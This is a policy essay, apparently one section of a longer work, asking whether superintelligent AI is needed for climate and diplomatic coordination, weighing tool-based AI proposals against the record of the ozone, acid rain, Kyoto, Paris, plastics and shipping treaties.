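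Levine also thinks people underrate the coordination we already have. A city gets about the right amount of bread each day because thousands of bakers and shopkeepers respond to prices. Scientific disciplines and languages also combine the thinking of enormous numbers of people, who keep improving them. A superintelligence would have to outperform all of this, which is harder than outperforming one clever person. Markets fail with carbon dioxide because in most places it costs nothing to release. Economists worked out long ago that the remedy is to charge for it, but legislators still have to pass the law.

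*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that a solution must be not only effective, quick and affordable but also morally acceptable to everyone, because so many parties would have to change what they do. The chapter, drafted at Stellenbosch University for *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries* (2026, edited by Flöther, Fay and Hoffmann), acknowledges that such a solution may not exist, in which case no amount of intelligence would find it.

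A policy needs enough support to pass and to survive attempts to repeal it, but it doesn't have to be acceptable to everyone. Singapore, for example, taxes carbon without the agreement of every resident. Enough support is still hard to secure by calculation, since people disagree about what they should have to accept. Dotson gives the example of trading off cost, reliability, fairness and emissions. An AI system could show what each choice would lead to, but it couldn't determine the right balance from the data, because the balance depends on what people value.

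### Whether help would come in time

*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is little reason to expect a machine that could solve the climate crisis before it is too late. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, not superintelligence. It says the world must cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 18 percent before the end of the decade to have even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. Meanwhile, the race to build such a machine is raising emissions.

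If the world starts now and cuts emissions steadily to zero over thirty years, it will emit as much in total as it would in fifteen years at today's rate. If it waits ten years for a superintelligence, with emissions unchanged, and then makes the same cut, it will emit twenty-five years' worth. To bring the total back down to fifteen, the superintelligence would have to help us complete the thirty-year cut in ten years. Dotson compares two paths for the United States and finds that delay more than quadruples total emissions, though the ratio depends heavily on the assumed length of the delay.

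A superintelligence might be able to go three times as fast. But many of the plants and vehicles that Temple describes would then have to be scrapped long before they wore out, over their owners' objections, which would make the politics harder.

The argument from time has a limit, because a country can cut emissions and build AI at the same time, and AI that arrives late can still help. Climate change has no single deadline after which further action is useless. Hattiangadi and colleagues cite a United Nations report that projects up to 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century, and an AI that arrived in 2040 could still reduce that warming. The argument does rule out doing little now because AI will deal with the problem later, which is roughly what Schmidt recommended.

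Hattiangadi and colleagues and the Stellenbosch chapter also doubt that AI will get that far, but their case for this is weaker. The chapter argues that there is no good reason to assume that a system fluent in language will also become creative in science. But in 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models, had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method the mathematician Volker Strassen discovered in 1969. Temple's gibe in 2024 that AI did little more than plagiarise journalism and help students cheat was soon out of date.

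Hattiangadi and colleagues ask why our machines would know how to build machines more intelligent than us if we don't know ourselves. They see no evidence that this is even remotely likely. But the paper they are criticising, by Alan Chan and co-authors including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, notes that AI research is already highly automated, which is some evidence. Hattiangadi and colleagues are more convincing when they say that progress could still stall because of hardware, training data or a missing idea.

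It is also unclear which abilities would improve. A system that excels at algorithms may or may not be good at getting a climate bill through a parliament. The chapter compares caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees, whose abilities suit their different ways of life and don't fall on one scale from stupid to clever. Kelly (2017) likewise denies that intelligence has a single dimension and calls it only one factor in progress.

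### Whether "political will" explains anything

Friedman says that willpower is missing, and Dotson says that political will is. Taken by itself, this explains very little, because the evidence that governments lacked the will to act is that they didn't act.

An account of political will is useful only if it identifies who would lose from a policy, how much they would lose and what they could do to stop it, before we know whether the policy passed. Aklin and Mildenberger's theory comes close, and it can be tested in a way that "they lacked the will" can't. It implies that climate policy will change when a different coalition wins power, and evidence that policy mostly follows what foreign governments do would count against it.

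Stoddard and colleagues write that governments have large unused opportunities to cut emissions "if the political will can be mobilized". As evidence that it can be, they cite the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments found vast sums as soon as they recognised a crisis. Dotson cites the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the recovery of the ozone layer.

These cases show that governments can move fast. But a government that rescued its banks or bought vaccines was protecting its own citizens, who would notice within months if it failed. Apollo was expensive, but it didn't require anyone to close a profitable business. In most of these cases the incentives already favoured action, so they don't show how to get the same effort when most of the benefit goes to foreigners and people who aren't born yet.

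Governments can change incentives, but doing it well takes skill. Suppose that closing a coal mine would be worth 100 to the rest of the country and would cost the mining region 20. If the government paid the region 30 in compensation, the region would come out 10 ahead and everyone else 70 ahead. But the region will agree only if it believes that it will get the money. If it thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that later governments will keep paying, it will value the offer at less than 20 and fight the closure.

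This is a commitment problem, in which one side can't bind itself to keep a promise it will later have reason to break. Paying in advance shifts the risk to the payer, because the region could take the money and keep the mine open. If the government buys the mine outright, the two sides need to trust each other much less.

Coming up with the idea of buying a mine does not require superintelligent AI. Friedman's proposal, a carbon tax that funds clean-energy dividends, is also meant to give voters something back from a policy that costs them money. But it is hard intellectual work to design such deals for thousands of industries and regions that all have reason to exaggerate their losses. The claim that we already know what to do is much truer of the engineering, such as how to replace a coal plant, than of the politics, such as how to get a coal region to vote for replacing it.

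Blaming political will also counts against superintelligence less than Friedman suggests. Alexander would agree that we don't lack information. He wants a Gardener because it could act without waiting for anyone to find the will. Friedman can say we don't need one only if he believes the people in power can change course some other way, and he isn't very encouraging about that. He admits that the "calcified state of American politics" will make it difficult to carry out his main recommendations, which are to rebuild the grid and agree with other countries on a carbon tax. He ends by warning Americans that their economy may stop being competitive, an appeal to self-interest that doesn't depend on willpower.

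It can also be hard to tell a lack of will from a high price. Suppose voters will accept a climate policy that costs them 2 percent of their income, but the one on offer costs 3 percent. One observer says that the voters lack the will and another says that clean energy is too expensive, but both are describing the same gap. If the cost fell to just under 2 percent, the policy could pass without any change in the voters. The $6 trillion a year in Friedman's story is a lot of money, enough to pay for his Oracle every two and a half years. Even Temple, who insists that new technology is "far from sufficient", accepts that cheaper and better alternatives make it easier to win support for hard choices.

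## The case that better tools short of superintelligence would be enough

Supporters of this position think that AI well short of superintelligence could give us most of the help that superintelligence could with pollution, climate change and war. After that, they say, something other than a lack of intelligence would limit further progress.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, offers a useful way to check this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggests asking how much faster or better a task gets done when we apply more intelligence and everything else stays the same. This is the task's marginal return to intelligence, a term adapted from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots, so its marginal returns to pilots are low.

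He lists five things that can hold up a task, however clever the people or machines doing it are. Two of them, the slow pace of the physical world and a lack of data, are the limits Kelly pointed out in *Thinkism*. The third is that some systems are so chaotic that a huge increase in computing power lets us predict them only a little further ahead. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, which block many things that would otherwise work. The fifth is the laws of physics, which nobody can break.

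Amodei finds it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, biology's most important discoveries could come at least ten times faster, partly because they often come years late. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Treaties, by contrast, often come late because some governments don't want them, and a new idea may not help with that.

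He describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can run as millions of copies at once. Whether that counts as superintelligence depends on how strictly one reads "far better than the best humans". His argument therefore doesn't show that ordinary tools are enough, but it helps us work out where more intelligence would stop being useful.

### One negotiation, step by step

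COP31 is the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. According to Carbon Brief's *Tracking negotiating texts at the COP31 climate summit* (2026), the central task at every such summit is to negotiate the wording of many legal agreements.

Before governments bargain, they need to know what warming will do and what limiting it would cost. AI can help a lot with this, but somebody has to collect the measurements, and the world economy of 2060 is too complex for anyone to predict with much confidence. Human constraints matter even at this stage. Countries at Antalya disagreed about the timing of the next major assessment by the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, according to the UN News report *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (allAfrica, 2026).

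Each government must then decide what it wants. An AI system might work out overnight what a proposed cut in emissions would cost each region and industry. But the cabinet would still have to choose which of them to disappoint, and ministers need time to consult, argue and change their minds.

The next step is bargaining. Just before the decisive week of the climate talks, allAfrica reported that they were deadlocked over finance, fossil fuels and adaptation to a warmer climate. A machine might find a package that nobody had considered, such as more money for adaptation in return for an earlier end to coal, but it can't find one that suits everyone if none exists.

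Greater intelligence may help more with drafting than with any other step, since AI systems already handle large amounts of text well. Negotiators at Antalya received a new draft of the main decision on 19 November, the day before the summit was due to end, according to *Chinese AI tools support emissions monitoring and climate resilience* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. An AI system could produce such a draft in minutes, but delegates would still have to consult their governments about it.

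Finally, parliaments may have to ratify the deal, and countries then have to carry it out. Elections are held on a schedule, and replacing power stations takes years. Removing carbon dioxide from the air also requires a physical minimum of energy, although current machines use far more.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agreement takes 60 months, with 24 spent on analysis and drafting and 36 on consultation, bargaining and ratification. AI that did the first part ten times faster would cut the total to 38.4 months, saving 21.6. A superintelligence that did it a thousand times faster would cut the total to just over 36 months, saving only about 2.4 more.

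Supporters of superintelligence can object that the 36 months aren't fixed. Amodei agrees that, over time, intelligence finds ways round the other factors, for example by improving the system of clinical trials. A superintelligence might find a deal so attractive that parliaments ratify it within weeks. The figures also assume that the talks succeed. Talks that fail because governments want incompatible things would just fail sooner with faster drafting.

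### What Amodei promises about peace

Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but he sees no strong reason to think it will "preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace," because it can help both sides of a conflict. He worries that better propaganda and surveillance would be especially useful to autocrats.

He proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI, use it to become militarily superior, and share the benefits with countries that support it. He hopes the coalition's adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing. Within countries, AI might help courts judge more impartially, citizens find common ground, and governments deliver the services they owe people. He calls these ideas "somewhat vague" and admits they may be unrealistically utopian. He is more hopeful about the climate because he expects AI-assisted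 research to make limiting warming much cheaper, though he says human factors matter there too.

His doubts deserve more weight than his hopes, since an AI company would gain from a more optimistic forecast. The plan for peace relies mainly on one side being stronger, and rivals may respond by trying harder to catch up.

### Why mathematics moved first

In 2026 AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. In September OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). Diplomacy had no comparable success. At the climate talks in Antalya, a pledge to make AI more sustainable attracted 80 endorsements while the negotiations were stuck.

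Amodei's five factors explain much of the difference. Mathematicians rarely need a laboratory and never need a foreign government's consent, and a computer can check their finished proofs. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in fields that people can advance by reasoning or simulation alone. James Tillman, writing in *ForeWord* (2026), the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, thinks AI can probably make better use of extra computing power on tasks where small steps forward are easy to recognise, as in mathematics. A negotiator may not know whether a concession brought a deal closer until the other side signs. Unlike a proof, a treaty also depends on people's support.

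But a few months of results are weak evidence of how useful AI will be in diplomacy. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to come into force after countries adopted it. If negotiators had started on a new treaty in September 2026 with the best AI available, they would have done little more than agree on an agenda by December. We would therefore expect no AI-assisted treaty yet, even if AI will turn out to be good at diplomacy. Tillman also expects the gains to spread to new fields as AI systems get better at recognising subtle progress.

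### Why not wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and that this may well begin within a decade. But they advise against leaving every problem to superintelligence. Waiting makes sense for some tasks. For example, if AI will soon be much better at finding new drugs, paying people to search by hand now has limited value. They give several reasons why other tasks can't wait.

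Some problems will arrive before superintelligence can help with them. For example, a group might use less advanced AI to seize a country, and if it succeeded, it would control the superintelligence that came later. Treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily make this much faster. Speed also isn't always desirable. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that if the United States had had only 24 hours to decide, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

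Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to share. In one of their examples, the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. The two options are equal on average, but most people would take the guarantee because the first fifth of a fortune is worth more to them than the last.

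This is a commitment problem, and *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that grand deals between major powers would probably need AI to help monitor and enforce them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that leaders may ignore good advice. Governments could already listen to impartial experts, but officials often choose advisers for loyalty or ideology. They might ignore a superintelligent adviser too. None of this shows that we can do without superintelligence, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want it to help with many problems as early as possible. Most of the problems they discuss would come from AI itself, but their point about slow treaties also applies to the climate.

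### Tools instead of a successor

Anthony Aguirre (2025) goes further in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, at least until we know how to do it safely. He also wants them to stop companies from building AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at the level of the best humans. That would leave "Tool AI", which people can keep under control because it lacks at least one of the three. For example, AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is extremely capable but only plays Go. A system that knows a great deal about everything but only answers questions is general and capable but not autonomous.

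Aguirre thinks we would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of superintelligence. We don't need an AI nuclear physicist, he says, because we have human ones who could do more with better tools. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer. But if superintelligence has benefits that tools can't provide, we can build it later, whereas we might not survive building it badly now. This argument is weaker for climate change, because warming continues while we wait.

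It is also hard to say what counts as a tool. Aguirre admits that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to increase the others. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes had a good deal of autonomy, and Amodei's AI would have all three properties, so the best evidence for what AI can do without superintelligence may come from systems that Aguirre would want to restrict. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 podcast episode *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements*, he again called for international cooperation to keep AI within limits, so his plan needs some of the cooperation that he hopes the tools will make easier.

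### Which tool for which obstacle

Forethought has published the most detailed proposals, in a series introduced by *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2026). In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours wants perhaps a few hundred people to work on tools like these. It guesses that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding a situation, failing to foresee the consequences or missing a less costly solution, rather than from a wish to do harm. The case for tools depends heavily on this guess, and the fossil fuel lobbyists are a clear exception to it.

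Forecasting tools could supply missing knowledge by estimating what a policy would do or warning of a crisis before it starts. 80,000 Hours notes that the market may produce such tools for financial trading, but that there is less incentive to build them for other purposes. Forecasts wouldn't help the 100 countries, though, because their problem isn't a lack of knowledge.

Monitoring tools address the fear that others will cheat. Suppose a country can save 10 by secretly breaking an agreement, and its partners would respond by withdrawing trade benefits worth 15. If the chance of being caught is 50 percent, the country expects to lose 7.5, so it cheats. If better monitoring raises the chance to 80 percent, it expects to lose 12, so it complies. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes an AI auditor that would examine one party's confidential records, answer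 only the questions both parties had agreed on, and then delete the data. Such an auditor could matter for arms agreements, but Forethought considers it one of the hardest tools to build because it has to be extremely reliable.

AI negotiation tools could help two sides reach a deal without revealing their limits to each other. A rich country might be willing to pay up to 70 to protect a forest whose owner would accept 60. If the country claims it can't go above 55 and the owner insists on 75, they may miss a deal that both want. In Forethought's design, each side would tell a neutral AI mediator its real limit, and the mediator could propose 65 without revealing either one. But if the country knows that the mediator splits the difference, it can report a limit of 62 and pay only 61. The owner has a similar reason to exaggerate, and if it reports 68, they miss the deal again. Forethought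 accepts that no mediator can completely remove the incentive to misreport. A superintelligent mediator would have the same problem unless it could discover the true limits without asking.

Forethought also says high-stakes negotiations need better security than anyone can provide today. Negotiators may also not want this much help. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) cites research in which humanitarian negotiators valued AI for finding and organising information but resisted systems that told them what to do.

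Drafting tools could address badly designed rules. Forethought imagines software that reads a proposed charter or treaty, predicts how the parties might exploit it, and suggests safer wording. If a treaty paid countries to plant trees, for example, the software might flag that countries could cut down old forests first. Such software could also help a small delegation with two lawyers keep up with a large one. However, some loopholes are deliberate, because governments that disagree sometimes choose vague wording so that both can sign. A tool that made the text precise could prevent them from reaching an agreement.

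### What both rivals say against tools

People who want a singleton object that tools don't enforce anything. In the monitoring example, the partners enforced the agreement by threatening to withdraw trade benefits. If they weren't willing to follow through, the cheat would lose nothing even if they caught it every time. Forethought likewise admits that AI arbitration is useful only if courts enforce its rulings or the contract enforces itself. A monitoring tool also wouldn't make a country join an agreement.

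But in this example, better monitoring gave the country a reason to keep an agreement it would otherwise have broken, without any world authority. This suggests that tools could make more agreements self-enforcing wherever countries already have something to withhold from one another and are willing to withhold it. They would help much less where a country has little to fear from its partners.

Those who think the obstacle is a lack of political will argue that tools serve whoever already holds power. Forethought expects that, by default, wealthy actors may benefit first and diplomats will adopt coordination tools later than businesses. It also warns that such tools could help companies fix prices or plotters organise a coup. Its paper *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how senior officials might seize power by gaining exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill at strategy and persuasion. 80,000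 Hours replies that truly malicious people are fairly rare and that we should give the tools to as many people as possible. But a coal company that isn't malicious could still use a forecasting tool to find out which legislators to lobby.

The objection applies at least as strongly to superintelligence, which would give even more power to whoever controlled it. It also matters which tools people build. Two sides of a dispute that both get better at lobbying may end up where they started after spending more money, whereas a better mediator can help them both gain. Aguirre thinks present AI can already mediate disputes between large groups, but that the market won't produce the tools to do it. A coal company will pay for help with lobbying, but it is less clear who would pay for a mediator at the climate talks.

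## What humanity has solved without it: treaties on pollution and climate

Governments have been trying to solve global environmental problems by treaty for about fifty years, long enough to test the claim that people can't do it by themselves. The results range from a recovering ozone layer to a plastics treaty that is two years late.

### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift upwards and destroy the ozone. By the mid-1980s a hole was opening over Antarctica every spring. The damage was far worse than scientists had forecast (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020, *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*).

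Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. At first it required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but within five years they had agreed to stop making CFCs almost entirely by 1996. Developing countries got an extra ten years, and rich countries set up a fund to pay for the developing countries' conversion. Every country has since ratified the treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, its members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. In November 2026 they agreed on another $695 million for the fund, $335 million of it left over from earlier years.

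Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and about 2066 over the Antarctic, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from the WMO, the UN's weather agency. The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributes its size that year to unusually strong winds around Antarctica. The 2026 hole would have been at least a million square miles larger if the air still held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

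The treaty has not prevented all emissions. In 2018 scientists noticed that one CFC was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Others traced much of the excess to eastern China, where factories had been making the gas illegally, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. The treaty's exemption for chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products has lasted longer. Its drafters assumed that only 0.5 percent of these chemicals would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that these emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Together with debris from spacecraft, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

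At the November meeting, governments couldn't agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Even the best environmental treaty needs constant maintenance, but it has worked for nearly forty years, and people wrote and enforced it without AI.

### Acid rain and leaded petrol

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and can kill fish in lakes hundreds of miles away. In 1979, countries from both sides of the Cold War signed a convention on air pollution that crosses borders. In a 1985 protocol to the convention, 21 countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. Together they cut their emissions by more than half.

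It isn't clear how much credit the protocol deserves. Britain and Poland, two of Europe's biggest polluters, refused to sign. Many of the countries that did sign had already planned deep cuts, because much of the acid was falling on their own forests and lakes. The United States never joined either. In 1990 Congress capped sulphur from power stations and let companies trade permits, and the stations now emit over 90 percent less than they did then. China cut its sulphur emissions by about three quarters in the decade after 2007 without a treaty requiring it to.

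Leaded petrol took much longer. Companies began selling it in 1923, and workers who made the additive were dying of lead poisoning by the following year. It also harms children's brains. Rich countries began to give it up in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, but more than 100 countries still sold it in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started a campaign with governments and oil companies to get rid of it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. UNEP estimates that ending its use prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year. (Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.)

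The poisonous additive stayed on sale for 98 years, which shows poor foresight. But the campaigners against it won, even though one manufacturer, Innospec, bribed foreign officials to keep buying it, as the company admitted in 2010.

But leaded petrol was a global problem only in the sense that nearly every country had it. A government that bans it protects its own children whatever the neighbours do, so there is little to gain from free riding. Cutting some of the sulphur likewise benefits the country that does it. These cases show that people all over the world can overcome ignorance, cost and stubborn producers, but they give much less evidence about whether people can overcome the incentive problem of the 100 countries.

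### Why most treaties stay small

Scott Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements explains why that problem is so hard. In the example, each cut costs 9.5 units and gives every country 1. If some of the countries sign a treaty and decide together whether to cut, they will do so only if they gain as a group. That takes at least ten members, because with nine each would lose 0.5 units (9 − 9.5), while with ten each would gain 0.5.

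| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0, because the other nine stop cutting |
| 11 | 1.5 | 10, because the other ten carry on |
| 100 | 90.5 | 99, because the other 99 carry on |

The treaty is stable only with ten members. If a country leaves a ten-member treaty, the treaty collapses and the country loses its gain of 0.5 units. If it leaves a larger one, it still benefits from the others' cuts. With ten members, each member gains 0.5 units and each of the 90 outsiders gains 10. The world gains 905 units in total, a tenth of the 9,050 it would gain if every country cut.

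More depressingly, the model implies that treaties attract nearly every country only when there is little to gain from them. If cutting cost 98.5 units instead of 9.5, the stable treaty would have 99 members, but even if all 100 countries cut, each would gain only 1.5 units. Wide membership is therefore weak evidence that a treaty achieves much.

Under this theory, the Montreal Protocol should not exist, because every country has joined it and it has achieved a great deal. Barrett attributes its success to the way it changed countries' payoffs.

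### When a penalty is believable

Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders. A country saves 8.5 by not cutting emissions, so it will join if it would lose more than that from the lost trade. If the loss were 9, all 100 countries would join, and none would suffer the loss.

Refusing to trade also hurts the countries that refuse. Suppose 99 countries have joined a treaty, and each loses 0.5 by refusing to trade with the last one. If the ban makes that country join, each member gains 1 from its cut in emissions, so the threat looks worthwhile. But if it holds out anyway, the members would do better to resume trade. The last country knows this, so it may not believe the threat. The threat is credible when carrying it out harms the members very little, or better still when they gain by it.

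The bans also work only if the treaty has enough members. If each member's ban causes an outsider a loss of 0.2, then 42 members can inflict a loss of only 8.4, and nobody else will join. With 43 members the loss is 8.6, and everyone will join. A treaty can solve this problem by taking effect only once enough countries have ratified it.

The Montreal Protocol did all of this. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. It banned members from trading CFCs with outsiders, and later from importing products that contained them. Members had good reason to enforce the ban, because otherwise production would have moved abroad, taking business from their own chemical companies.

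Rich countries hardly needed the threat. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying with the protocol would cost the country $21 billion. It put the benefit at about $1.4 trillion if the US acted alone, mainly from preventing skin cancer deaths over many decades, and about $3.6 trillion if other countries also complied. Even if these estimates were much too high, the benefits would still exceed the cost.

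China and India, by contrast, had few refrigerators, wanted many more, and could make CFCs cheaply. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after rich countries had agreed to pay for their switch away from CFCs. The payments and the trade ban had made joining better for them than staying out. In this part of the ozone story, people did overcome an incentive problem between countries.

The producers' interests also mattered. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for years. In 1986 it backed international limits, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the substitutes, and if American rules were coming anyway, it preferred rules that also bound its competitors. Most of the substitutes weren't on the market in 1987, and the treaty created the demand that made them worth developing.

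Some of the substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to phase those down too. The US Senate, which has long been an obstacle to climate treaties, approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with the support of American companies that had the next generation of substitutes ready. Solomon and colleagues write that the Montreal Protocol, which governments wrote to protect the ozone layer, has prevented more warming than any other treaty.

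### Why Kyoto did not work

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. It set no limits for developing countries and no penalties for countries that stayed out.

The Kyoto Protocol required countries that missed their emissions targets to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30 percent added. But each country had to agree to its own next target, so it could hold out for one loose enough to offset the penalty, or it could leave, as Canada did. Countries were so slow to ratify the second round of targets that it came into force only on 31 December 2020, the day the round ended.

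The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, but Russia and Ukraine did so without trying, because their industries had collapsed with the Soviet Union. Global emissions kept rising, mostly in countries with no target. The treaty was quite good at getting its members to comply, a problem international law already handles fairly well, but bad at getting countries to join and promise something difficult.

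Kyoto also offered the biggest emitter a poor bargain. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated in 2000 that the treaty would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Economists have since raised their estimates of the damage from climate change, but the contrast with the ozone figures is so large that it would remain even after a large correction. Oil companies in 1997 also had no replacement for oil comparable to DuPont's substitutes for CFCs.

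The Kyoto Protocol could hardly have copied the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, because CFCs were in a small number of products, whereas people use fossil fuels to make or move almost everything. Banning trade in such goods with non-members would have meant banning most trade with them. This would have badly hurt the members themselves, so nobody would have believed the threat.

A smaller penalty is more believable. In January 2026 the European Union began charging importers for the carbon that foreign factories emit in making steel, cement and a few other goods. The charge falls if the exporting country already makes its factories pay for carbon. European steelmakers pay for their own emissions, so they have good reason to want the charge enforced, much as American chemical companies wanted the CFC ban enforced. But the charge applies only to a few goods sold in Europe, so for most countries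 it is far below the equivalent of 8.5.

### What Paris has achieved

Unlike Kyoto, the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and imposes no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined, which is unsurprising given how little joining commits them to. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026.

UNEP estimates each year how much the world will warm by 2100. Greenpeace International puts the projections from around the time of the Paris Agreement at 3 to 3.5°C. PBL, a Dutch government research agency, gives the figures for 2024 and 2025 in *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). The latest figures come from the October 2026 report, as covered in Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

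| UNEP report | Warming under current policies | Warming if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Projections of warming have fallen since the Paris Agreement, but 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025 came from changes in UNEP's methods. Between 2025 and 2026, the projection under current policies didn't improve, and the one based on pledges got worse. UNEP had already warned that US withdrawal from the agreement would raise the pledge-based projection by about 0.1°C.

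Greenhouse gas emissions have roughly levelled off, but they aren't falling. Countries emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions growth has slowed from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent a year since 2016.

Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) reports an uncertainty range from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent, so emissions may not fall at all. Part of the expected decline comes from the war in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies, rather than from climate policy. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those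 from deforestation and other changes in land use, are still rising slightly, to 43.3 billion tonnes.

To limit peak warming to 1.7 or 1.8°C and bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100, the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035. Countries' pledges add up to a cut of 11 to 15 percent, and many countries aren't on course to meet even those.

It is hard to say how much of the progress is due to the Paris Agreement. UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But Aklin and Mildenberger would say that governments adopted those policies for domestic reasons, and the falling cost of clean energy would have cut some emissions without any treaty. The case for Paris is that regular pledges and reviews gave supporters of climate policy in each country commitments to hold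 their governments to. That is plausible, but we can't check what would have happened without the agreement. The next round of talks, in Antalya in November 2026, ended without an agreement.

### Plastics and shipping

Two sets of negotiations that are still under way look more like distributive conflicts, with recognisable winners and losers, than like free riding.

Governments began talks on a treaty to end plastic pollution in 2022 and gave themselves two years to finish (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). A session in Geneva in August 2025 ended without a deal (PINA, *Historic missed opportunity, plastic treaty talks end in Geneva with no deal*, 2025). The main dispute is over whether to limit plastic production or only deal with the waste. Companies make most plastic from oil and gas, and countries that sell oil and gas oppose a limit. Since the talks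 in practice require consensus, a few of these countries can block an agreement.

Governments will try again to agree on a plastics treaty in Nairobi in March 2027, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. The chair thinks a deal is possible then, but perhaps only because the treaty will contain less. The latest draft leaves hydrocarbons out of the treaty's scope, and Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch* argues that it abandons any attempt to reduce plastic.

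The shipping talks came much closer to success. Ships produce about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates them, approved a draft framework with a fuel standard and a price on emissions. Governments were due to adopt it that October. The United States threatened supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions, and governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

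A year later they postponed it again, when the IMO's session in London ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote on the framework. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries supported the framework's basic design but a handful did not. The United States and Saudi Arabia, both large oil producers, oppose any compulsory carbon price, as MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports. The United States wants a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as an alternative fuel.

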